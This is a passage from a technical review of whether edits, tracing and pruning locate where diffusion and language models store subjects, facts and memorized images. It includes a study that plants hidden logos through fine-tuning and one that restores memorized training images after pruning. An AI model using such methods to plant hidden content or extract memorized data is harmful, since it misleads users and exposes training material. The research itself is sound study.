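Custom Diffusion teaches new subjects through the cross-attention keys and values, and *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* restricted its fine-tuning to cross-attention because of that work. Yet restoring a single cross-attention layer mostly fails to bring back objects the model could already generate. The two kinds of experiment differ too much to prove that cross-attention is a good place to teach new subjects even though the model generates existing objects elsewhere, but this may be partly true.

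Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, while Custom Diffusion trains the keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers. Text reaches the U-Net only through these layers, so the word "dog" can affect the image only through them. Suppose, for illustration, that their contributions to drawing a dog add up to 16 and that a recognizable dog needs at least 12. Two neighbouring layers contribute 3 each, and the other 14 share the remaining 10. Restoring any single layer adds at most 3, which is too little for a recognizable dog, even though the layers jointly produce one.

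Another difference is that tracing copies activations, while fine-tuning changes weights. A layer's activations reflect everything the network has computed up to that point. Halfway through a clean run, the partly denoised image already contains much of the dog, so the copied activations probably carry information about it too. Restoring them can bring the dog back even if that layer's weights hold no information about dogs.

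In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues restored one ResNet layer and replaced the whole caption with random noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The objects still came back, so the restored layer's activations must have contained enough information to draw them. But the noise did not apply to the three cross-attention layers before this ResNet layer, so the text could already have entered there. The experiment is evidence against the idea that every cross-attention layer has to keep supplying an object's appearance, but it does not show which weights produced that appearance.

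Personalization adds an individual that was not in the pretraining data, whereas causal tracing examines classes the model has already learned. Even a complete account of how Stable Diffusion draws ordinary dogs would not show where training could add a particular new dog.

### Withholding the prompt from a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models and found that the results did not carry over. They therefore introduced a different test, LocoGen. Cross-attention layers normally all receive the same text vectors, but LocoGen gives a few of them a different prompt. For example, most layers might receive "Snoopy" while a small group receives "a dog". If the picture then shows an ordinary dog, they conclude that the small group controls whether Snoopy appears.

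The number of possible groups grows very quickly with their size, so they tried only groups of adjacent layers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they settled on groups of two, which gives 15 candidates among its 16 cross-attention layers. For objects and styles, they chose the group whose pictures matched the original prompt least. The table compares the two methods:

| Model | Causal U-Net layers (tracing) | Single causal state in the text encoder (tracing) | Cross-attention layers that control objects (LocoGen) |
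|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Many | Yes | 2, starting at layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Many | Yes | 3, starting at layer 8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | About 5% of layers | No | 5, starting at layer 15 of 70 |
| DeepFloyd | None strong | No | Depends on the prompt |

DeepFloyd is a text-to-image model with a different kind of text encoder. In it, "the British Monarch" depended on layers starting at 6 and "the President of the United States" on layers starting at 12, so even two facts of the same kind had different locations.

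Tracing tests whether restoring one layer is enough to bring an object back, while LocoGen tests whether the object remains when a few layers don't get their normal input. This difference can explain why most cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion fail the tracing test even though a pair of them can control an object. In the illustration above, both results occur in the same network. Restoring one layer adds at most 3 of the 12 needed, but withholding the word from the two strongest layers leaves only 10, and the dog disappears.

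Withholding the prompt from these layers usually weakens a concept but often leaves part of it in the picture. Five people rated 132 pairs of pictures on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change), and 92.58% of the ratings were above 1. Only 39% of the ratings for objects and 14% of those for styles were a 5.

LocoGen gives better evidence of the layers' normal role than any fine-tuning experiment, because it intervenes on the base model and on concepts the model can already draw. It changes only the text those layers receive, not their weights. If Snoopy turns into an ordinary dog, his name has to reach those layers for the model to draw him. The shape of his nose could still come from the weights of later layers, which respond to the signal the name produces.

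Basu and colleagues also switched off a few outputs in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing those that differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 outputs weakened the artist's style but also somewhat reduced picture quality. This again suggests that the layers help produce styles, but the outputs were chosen because they respond to the name, so switching them off may only stop the name from having its usual effect.

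### Attention scores in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues extended this work to three diffusion transformers, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025). They ranked a model's blocks with an attention-contribution score, which measures how strong a signal the image patches receive from the words for a concept. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, later applied the same kind of score to another type of generator. For an image patch $p$, they write it as

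$$s_p = \left\lVert \left[\, \sum_{j \in I} a^{1}_{pj} v^{1}_j \,;\; \dots \,;\; \sum_{j \in I} a^{H}_{pj} v^{H}_j \,\right] \right\rVert$$

Here $I$ is the set of words that name the concept, $a_{pj}$ is the patch's attention weight on word $j$, and $v_j$ is that word's value vector. The superscripts number the layer's $H$ parallel attention heads, and the formula joins their results into one vector. With a single head and a single word, an attention weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 4 give a score of 2, while a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1 give 0.9. A block can therefore score highly even when its attention to the concept is low, if the word's value vector is long.

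To check the ranking, Zarei and colleagues gave the highest-scoring blocks a prompt without the concept and gave the other blocks the original prompt. The concept then tended to disappear from the picture, which shows that these blocks affect it. No single set of blocks worked for every concept. *FairFlow* (2026), a paper on bias in diffusion transformers, concludes from this line of work that generators are "internally structured rather than homogeneous".

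The score alone would be weaker evidence. In the form given above, it depends partly on the arbitrary scale of a block's value matrix, as a layer's relative weight change does. Zarei and colleagues report in an appendix that an exhaustive search over groups of blocks did slightly better than the score, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for where a model's knowledge is. Withholding the prompt avoids the scale problem, but like LocoGen it identifies the blocks that need to receive a concept's name, not the weights that hold its appearance.

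### Edits that worked only at the traced layer

The strongest argument for reading these locations as storage comes from edits that worked at the traced site and failed elsewhere. In the 2023 study, Basu and colleagues removed concepts from Stable Diffusion by changing one matrix in the text encoder. This was the output matrix $W$ of a self-attention layer, and they found its new value by solving

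$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

For example, when the edit removes Van Gogh's style, $k_i$ is the matrix's input vector at the last word of the painter's name. The target $v_i$ is the output of the original matrix $W_0$ for a replacement, such as "painting". The right-hand term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The problem has an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a second.

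The edit removed styles and objects and corrected outdated facts when applied to the first self-attention layer, which tracing had identified. With prompts such as "the President of the United States", the pictures' similarity to the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers had almost no effect. Tracing correctly predicted where this edit would work, which is evidence that location matters.

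But the edit seems to change what a name leads to rather than what the model can draw. When Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. After they removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry Night painting" got around the edit. They note that the concepts remain in the U-Net, so a suitable prompt might still bring them out. The details of the tower's appearance therefore survived an edit at the only causal state in the text encoder. That layer controlled access to those details through certain words but did not hold the details themselves.

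Such edits also worked outside the traced layer. In the same study, methods that fine-tune the U-Net removed styles and objects about as well as the text-encoder edit, although much more slowly. In 2024, Basu and colleagues applied the same kind of exact solution to the keys and values of the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen had identified. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this was about as good as the text-encoder edit for styles, better for facts and slightly worse for objects. Similar edits therefore worked in the same model through both the text encoder and cross-attention, although tracing had classed most of the cross-attention layers as non-causal.

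The failures in the other text-encoder layers also need careful interpretation. The edit changes one word's output in one layer, and if that layer is a later one, other words have already absorbed information from the original name. A different change to the same layer might have worked. The comparison covers only one editing formula rather than the best possible edit at each site, and it concerns replacing known concepts rather than teaching new ones.

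Conversely, an edit can fail at layers that normally control a concept. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen identified layers that control particular concepts, but editing the keys and values there produced meaningless pictures. Basu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the text encoder, which lets each word's representation draw on every other word, so that information about Van Gogh is not concentrated at the last word of the name. In other models, they found that editing only the chosen layers worked better than editing all the cross-attention layers for some objects and facts, but they show only sample pictures.

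### DreamBooth on nine of 28 blocks

The editing results concern existing concepts. Zarei and colleagues also tested whether the locations they had identified help to teach a new subject, which is more directly relevant to inferring where a model stores subjects. They used their score to select 9 of a model's 28 blocks and ran DreamBooth on only those blocks. This performed better than fine-tuning the whole model.

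Zarei and colleagues scored the blocks with the subject's class, so any other dog would have led to the same nine blocks. Even if a new dog is easiest to add in these blocks, that is weak evidence that the model stores individual dogs there. At most, this suggests that a new member of a class is easier to add where the class noun has a strong influence.

Zarei and colleagues calculated their identity score on surrounding classes, such as huskies, so a high score means that the model still draws other dogs properly. It shows that the restricted edit did less damage, but it does not measure likeness to the new subject.

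The main weakness is the lack of a comparison with other blocks. The only baseline was full fine-tuning, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run with nine random blocks or nine of the remaining 19. Training a third of the blocks could reduce the damage to other content whichever blocks are chosen, because less of the model changes. Restricted edits can do well without tracing, as Li and Zhu's method did.

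A run with nine random blocks would separate these explanations. If it did equally well, the advantage would come from restricting the edit. If it did worse, the chosen blocks would be better places to teach a dog, though possibly because the word "dog" has more influence there.

### Later experiments with other layers as controls

Comparisons of this kind are still rare. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for intervening on diffusion models, points out that researchers who study language models have much more mature tools for causal analysis.

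*FreeCus* (2025) compared layers in a 57-layer diffusion transformer. Its method depicts a new subject without training by sharing attention features from the user's photograph with the picture that the model is generating. Sharing them in ten "vital" layers worked better than sharing them in ten randomly chosen other layers, while sharing them in all 57 tended to copy and paste the photograph. But the subject's details came from the photograph, so the comparison shows only which layers are good at passing such details on.

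*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning Diffusion Transformers via Dynamic Patch Sampling and Block Skipping* (2026) looked for the blocks that matter most for personalization by training LoRA edits in all blocks of a diffusion transformer, then masking the edits in different ranges of blocks. Masking the edits in the middle blocks made the subject disappear, and the paper concludes that these blocks have a critical role in "encoding subject-specific information". This is a partial version of the undo test. It shows which parts of this edit the new subject depended on when training could change every block. That helps in deciding which blocks to train next time, but the masked weights were not part of the base model, so the result does not show where the base model stores subjects.

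Jiang and colleagues ran the most systematic controls, although on visual autoregressive models, which draw a coarse picture first and then add detail at increasing resolutions. They scored every combination of layer, resolution and position in the image, and intervened on 5% of these combinations to remove concepts that the model already knew. The table gives CLIP scores for one model, Infinity, averaged over 500 prompts:

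| Where they intervened | Match with the concept (lower means better removal) | Match with the background (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Removing a concept worked much better at the highest-scoring combinations, and the background hardly changed. The same number of random combinations did worse on both measures, so limiting the number of places changed does not explain the result. This is good evidence that the chosen combinations normally help draw those concepts.

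For personalization, Jiang and colleagues again chose the places from the subject's class and compared the result only with full fine-tuning. The restricted version scored better for following the prompt and for identity. It did not confine the edit to 5% of the weights, however. They trained a LoRA edit and switched its effect on or off for each combination:

$$\tilde h_{l,s,p} = h_{l,s,p} + M_{l,s,p}\, \Delta h_{l,s,p}$$

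Here $h$ is the original activation at layer $l$, resolution $s$ and position $p$, $\Delta h$ is the change from LoRA, and $M$ is 1 at the chosen places and 0 elsewhere. A transformer layer normally applies the same weights at every position, so two positions can differ in $M$ while using the same LoRA weights. The mask therefore determines where in the computation the edit takes effect, which is different from a location in the model's parameters.

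Their experiments on hidden advertising show how much the location of an edit can matter for new content. They fine-tuned a model on pictures of which 10% contained a logo, and checked how often the logo appeared for prompts that did not mention it. It appeared in 4.2% of the pictures after full fine-tuning, and in 51.5% when they edited only the places that respond strongly to a suitable context, such as a coffee cup. They did not test random places, so part of this gap may come from the restriction itself. Some of the logos were synthetic designs that the model had never seen, so it could not have stored them at the chosen places before fine-tuning, even if editing there worked much better.

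## Language-model experiments comparing edit success with location

Experiments on which parts of an image generator produce a subject have so far been mostly separate from those on which parts can be trained to add one. To test whether a successful edit is evidence of location, researchers have to locate each item without editing the model, then measure how well editing each part works for that same item. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for image subjects, but language-model researchers have made it for facts and for truthfulness. In their experiments, a successful edit was very weak evidence of location.

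### Tracing and editing the same facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. They chose 652 facts that it completes correctly, such as the city a landmark is in, and located each one by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer, then restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. In one example, noise in "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

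They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer, the edit's rewrite score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

so a score of 1 means that the model has become certain of the falsehood. If tracing shows where a fact is and facts are easiest to change where they are, a large tracing effect at a layer should go with a high rewrite score there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

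Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. In one, the edit erases a fact instead of replacing it. In another, called Fact Forcing, the model receives the noisy name and the edit has to make it give the right answer anyway. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores a regression explains with and without the tracing effect:

| Task and editing method | Edit layer alone | Edit layer and tracing effect |
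|---|---|---|
| Replace the fact, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Replace the fact, fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Erase the fact, fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Knowing where tracing located a fact hardly helped predict whether an edit would work, even when the edit was meant to erase the fact. Tracing results were modestly related to edit success only in Fact Forcing, where the goal is to restore the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

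ROME's result alone would be less convincing, because ROME almost never failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But fine-tuning, whose success varied more, gave the same result. The result was also the same for a subset of 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This counts against the idea that every edit worked because every layer held part of the fact.

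Unreliable tracing could also produce a low correlation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. The experiment on GPT-J shows that ROME can succeed at almost any layer, and that its success at a layer does not confirm the tracing result there. Because tracing may be unreliable, the experiment does not show that facts have no location. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

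### Fitting the best edit at each site

Wang and Veitch tested truthfulness in general rather than knowledge of a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether an answer is truthful. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

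Their first edit used an existing method, which adds a fixed vector at each selected head, pointing from the average activation for untruthful answers to the average for truthful ones. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since evasive answers could score well on truthfulness alone. Editing the 16 probed heads worked far better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Because the random sets were the same size, this looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads.

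The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edit instead of using the recipe. For a set $S$ of heads in one layer, the trained edit changes the layer's result from $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ joins the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix that carries head $h$'s output to the rest of the network. Training determines $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $b_h$, which sets its direction. With this method, editing the 16 probed heads worked about as well as editing all the heads in the model, but so did editing many of the random sets, including some that had seemed useless under the recipe.

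They then edited one head at a time. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had a highly accurate probe. If the same share holds across the model, about 210 of the 1,024 heads would work, although a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error. A random set of 16 heads would then contain at least one of them about 98% of the time, which would explain why random sets did so well.

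These numbers give a rough value for the Bayes factor from the theory section. Suppose a head that stored truthfulness would certainly pass the test, and about 21% of other heads would pass too. A success then multiplies the odds of storage by at most $1/0.21$, or about 4.8. If exactly one head stored truthfulness and each was equally likely to be that head, a successful edit would raise a head's chance from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214. For sets of 16 heads, the factor would be close to 1.

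The single-head edits are less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch restrict $b_h$ so that the edit acts only through the chosen head, but $a$ can still use information from all 32 heads in the layer. The comparison between probed and random heads is still fair, because this was true of both. Location still mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the full edit.

### How a weak edit makes a site look special

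The recipe uses the same activations as the probe, and its vector is the difference between the average activations for truthful and untruthful answers. That vector is likely to be useful at heads where the probe is accurate, because the two averages are clearly different there, but it may be mostly noise at the other heads. The recipe is therefore likely to fail at those other heads, even if a better edit would succeed there.

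Suppose the best possible edit at either of two heads would improve the score by 10 points, and any other edit gains 10 points multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the best one. If the recipe's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the best direction at one head and 0.1 at the other, it gains 9 points at the first head and 1 at the second. This difference comes entirely from the recipe, because the best edit would gain the same amount at both heads.

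A random control is therefore not enough if the edit favours the site being tested. The same problem could affect the closed-form edits in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which worked only at the traced layer.

With trained edits, the probed heads did keep a small advantage over random heads on one measure, multiple-choice accuracy, though the gap was smaller than with the recipe. This measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of answers, without having it write its own. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write neither, because both may be improbable. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it writes, though they caution that this is not rigorous evidence of localization either.

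### Dormant pathways

An edit can succeed at a layer that normally contributes nothing by opening a route that the model does not otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied only the part along one direction $v$, a vector of length one. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the activation for another input, the result is

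$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ also varies with the input, but it is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always zero, like the idle unit in the network worked by hand earlier.

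Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, leaving $h_3$ alone. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as one would expect if this direction carried the input. But along this direction the two inputs differ only in $h_1$, and the patch affects the output only through $h_2$, although neither unit normally passes the input on.

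Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. They used sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went out. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position, while the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that feed-forward part to switch the model's answer, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that the preference is gone on average:

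| What they patched | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected of a place that carries the signal. In the feed-forward part, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching everything had almost none and slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that large effect depended on a component that the next matrix ignores. Makelov and colleagues could even find a more effective direction after replacing the feed-forward weights with random matrices, which cannot have stored anything.

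The same mechanism can explain ROME's success across layers. ROME replaces a layer's output matrix $W$ with $W + ab^\top$. If $k$ is the activation that enters this matrix for "Eiffel Tower", the new output is

$$(W + ab^\top)k = Wk + a\,(b \cdot k)$$

Choosing $b$ so that $b \cdot k = 1$ adds the vector $a$ to the output, whatever $W$ contained before. The edit works if the layer receives an activation that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from other subjects and later layers respond to $a$. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, Makelov and colleagues found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 behave almost like interventions along a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduced the rewrite scores to below 0.001.

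### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and argue that these directions reflect how a network really distributes information over its units. They point out that the test for an illusion also classifies $h_3$ alone as one, although it is the obviously genuine direction in the three-unit network. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

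That number holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. The formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the shortened vector to that length gives 5 again. But the dormant direction also gives 5 when rescaled this way, so both pass the rescaled test. A network with a single output is too simple for this test to distinguish them, and the measurements in GPT-2 are better evidence.

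Wu and colleagues also criticize those measurements. Patching the trained feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The preference score can be high even when the answer stays the same. For example, the score is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes half of the preference still matters. Another criticism is that Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply force one answer and might not work for any other fact.

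Makelov and colleagues concede that the feed-forward layer might instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch might release one of them. They think this is unlikely to be common, partly because effective directions exist even with random weights. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also concluded that the feed-forward activations carry hardly any information about the names' positions. Both groups therefore agree on this layer's normal role. They disagree about how to describe what an intervention can make it do, but the choice of description matters little for the question of storage.

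### Later evidence on whether facts have a location

Some later experiments suggest that many facts have no single location. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) used several wordings of each fact to look for "knowledge neurons", the feed-forward units that seem responsible for an answer. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts had inconsistent neurons across wordings under all three search methods. The cut-off between consistent and inconsistent is somewhat arbitrary, but the results of erasing neurons support the distinction. The effect of erasing the neurons found for one wording carried over to other wordings with a score of only 0.04 for inconsistent facts, compared with 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but did much more damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

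Other work supports some form of localization. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified parameter vectors that seem to encode particular concepts and found that disabling them removed the associated knowledge. This is more direct evidence than a successful rewrite, because it concerns parameters that the model already used. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, report a "stark difference" in unlearning and editing results between sites chosen by different methods. Their controls include random components with the same number of parameters, and one of their methods chooses sites by finding the layers where the model looks up a fact rather than by tracing its output. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also reports that selecting individual neurons produces better edits than earlier tracing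 methods, which often disturbed similar but unrelated facts.

These results need not contradict the experiments on GPT-J. Some layers may well hold a fact, and an edit there may generalize better or do less damage, even though a cruder edit almost anywhere can change the answer. Side effects also depend on more than location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. Models in which different pieces of knowledge were more separate lost less of the knowledge they were meant to retain.

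The clearest test is an experiment where the location is known in advance. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught language models the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the trainable weights. The models learned many of the details, so random weights were enough to add new facts, as the theory predicts.

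Boglioni and colleagues then tested several methods for making the models forget. To check whether each method had changed the right weights, they estimated the probability that a weight inside the true site showed more signs of editing than one outside it, which would be 0.5 by chance. SimNPO, the best existing method at suppressing the email addresses, reached only 0.515. It suppressed them almost as well as a method that was given the true site, while mostly changing other weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, likewise found that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters.

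Knowing where a fact is stored can still help to remove it. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other personal data, fewer of the email addresses returned if they had confined the forgetting to the true location. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was equally resistant to their return. Weights chosen at random can therefore come to hold a fact, but the experimenters chose that location, so it doesn't show where the model kept its older knowledge.

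### How far the results carry over to image subjects

Inferring location from edit success is probably weak for image generators too, since no published experiment seems to show that it is safer there. The proportions are much less likely to carry over. Alpaca-7B can already give truthful answers, so an edit may only need to make those answers more likely, and a small change at one head may be enough. But an edit that teaches an image generator a particular dog must supply the dog's face, markings and build, so the share of sites where such an edit works could be far smaller than 5 in 24.

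Replacing a fact also differs from adding a subject. GPT-J already has representations of both Paris and Rome, so moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome only requires connecting its name to a different existing answer. A diffusion model learning a new dog has no existing answer to connect V* to. The invented people in the LACUNA experiment are a closer parallel, because a phone number is as arbitrary as the pattern of a dog's coat. However, the training data in that experiment contained billions of words and word fragments, while an image model is personalized with only a few photographs.

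*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that are somewhat more like image generators. These models start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Edits worked across a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the traced one but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly. One-word answers were easy to change, but longer ones often failed at the same layers because the edit had been trained only on fully masked answers, not the partly filled ones the model also produces along the way. Adding partly filled answers to the training largely fixed the problem without changing the edit's location. An edit at a given site can therefore fail on complicated content because of how it was trained. DreamBooth avoids this mistake because it trains on pictures at every level of noise.

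A test like the one on GPT-J would have to use subjects that the image generator can already draw, such as Snoopy. For each subject, it would have to compare how strongly each layer affects the subject with how easily an edit to that layer can change it.

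## Removal experiments: what deleting weights shows about memorized images

Removal experiments, unlike personalization, start with something the base model can already produce. Researchers delete some of the model's weights and check whether the model can still produce it. The most thorough of these experiments concern memorized images, which are training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly. Researchers can measure whether the copy is gone by comparing the model's output with the training picture.

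Removal experiments usually use Stable Diffusion 1.4, because a public list identifies 500 training captions that make it copy training images. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces the whole image whatever noise it starts from, while in template memorization it reproduces only part of the image, such as the layout of a phone-case advertisement. Researchers measure copying with SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images, and usually count a score above 0.7 as a copy.

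### How NeMo selects neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for individual images. They defined a neuron as one output of a cross-attention value matrix and searched seven such layers, in the downsampling half and the middle of the U-Net. The model's first denoising step depends heavily on the starting noise when the caption is ordinary, but heads towards the same picture every time when the caption is memorized. The similarity of the first steps from ten different starting noises is therefore a quick measure of memorization.

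For each memorized caption, their method, NeMo, works as follows:

1. Compare each neuron's activation $a$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over captions that are not memorized:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

2. Switch off every neuron for which $z$ is above 5 or below −5. If the first steps are still too similar, lower this threshold, add the most active neurons in each layer and try again.
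3. Switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and keep in the selection only those whose return restores the copying.

The final selection had a median of four neurons per verbatim caption, and just one neuron for 28 captions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the typical similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. This matched control, which most personalization experiments lack, shows that the selected neurons matter for copying from the caption they were selected for.

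These neurons probably do not hold the picture, though. Two neurons in the first layer accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions, and one of them was responsible for several podcast covers. Each neuron has 768 incoming weights, one for each number in a word's vector, and outputs a single number per word. That leaves very little room for the details of several pictures, each of which has 16,384 numbers even when compressed. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

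In a comparison with other methods, adding ten random tokens to the caption lowered the similarity to 0.03 without changing any weights. So when a copy disappears, the model may still have everything it learned about the picture.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced much of what triggers copying to a part of the text encoding that contains none of the caption's words. The encoding always has 77 vectors, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. When they blanked the vectors for the caption's words, the pictures still resembled the original copies, with a similarity of 0.42. When they instead blanked the end marker and the padding, the similarity fell to 0.04, but this also ruined the pictures. Milder changes to the end marker and padding suppressed copying without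 spoiling the pictures, again without changing any of the model's weights.

### The argument for a shared subspace

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, pruned a different part of the network, the second layer of each feed-forward block. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input over a set of memorized captions, much like the score that Liao and colleagues used for personalization. From the top 1% of weights in each row, they selected those that scored higher on the memorized captions than on an empty prompt. They combined the selections from the first few denoising steps and set those weights to zero.

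Chavhan and colleagues drew ten sets of ten captions and, for each set, separately selected which weights to prune. The selections overlapped heavily, and pruning the weights selected from any one set also reduced copying for captions outside it. They concluded that memorized images share a small set of weights, which they call a compact and "potentially unique" subspace. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on data in which 100 pictures each appeared 50 times. A search for copied pictures found eight before pruning and none afterwards.

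The effect on other captions is the best evidence, because the selection could not have been fitted to them. The overlap is less convincing because, as with Liao and colleagues' score, large weights tend to rank highly every time. Comparing the score with the score for an empty prompt does not correct for this, because the weight's size appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. It shows only whether the weight's input is more active than it would be without text, so a weight that responds to almost any caption can pass.

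A shared set of weights is also unlikely to be where the model stores what distinguishes one picture from another. If weights found using ten captions also matter for hundreds of others, they probably do something common to all copying. Some pruning is meant to reduce copying without locating any picture. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes removing the attention heads that contribute least at low noise levels and then fine-tuning, so that the model has less capacity to memorize.

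### Bringing the images back after pruning

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all five from the NeMo paper, tested whether pruning had really removed the images. It used the 500 memorized captions and reported its main results for the 112 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies verbatim. Before pruning, the model reproduced 98% of these images from their captions in at least one of ten attempts. Pruning cut this to 20% with NeMo and 0% with Wanda.

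They then optimized the text embedding, the set of vectors that the U-Net receives in place of the caption, without changing the pruned weights. The share of reproduced images rose back to 99% for NeMo and 72% for Wanda. Pruning had therefore mostly broken the connection between the caption and the picture. They also applied NeMo again to the newly found embeddings, but after five rounds of pruning, new embeddings still brought back 99% of the images.

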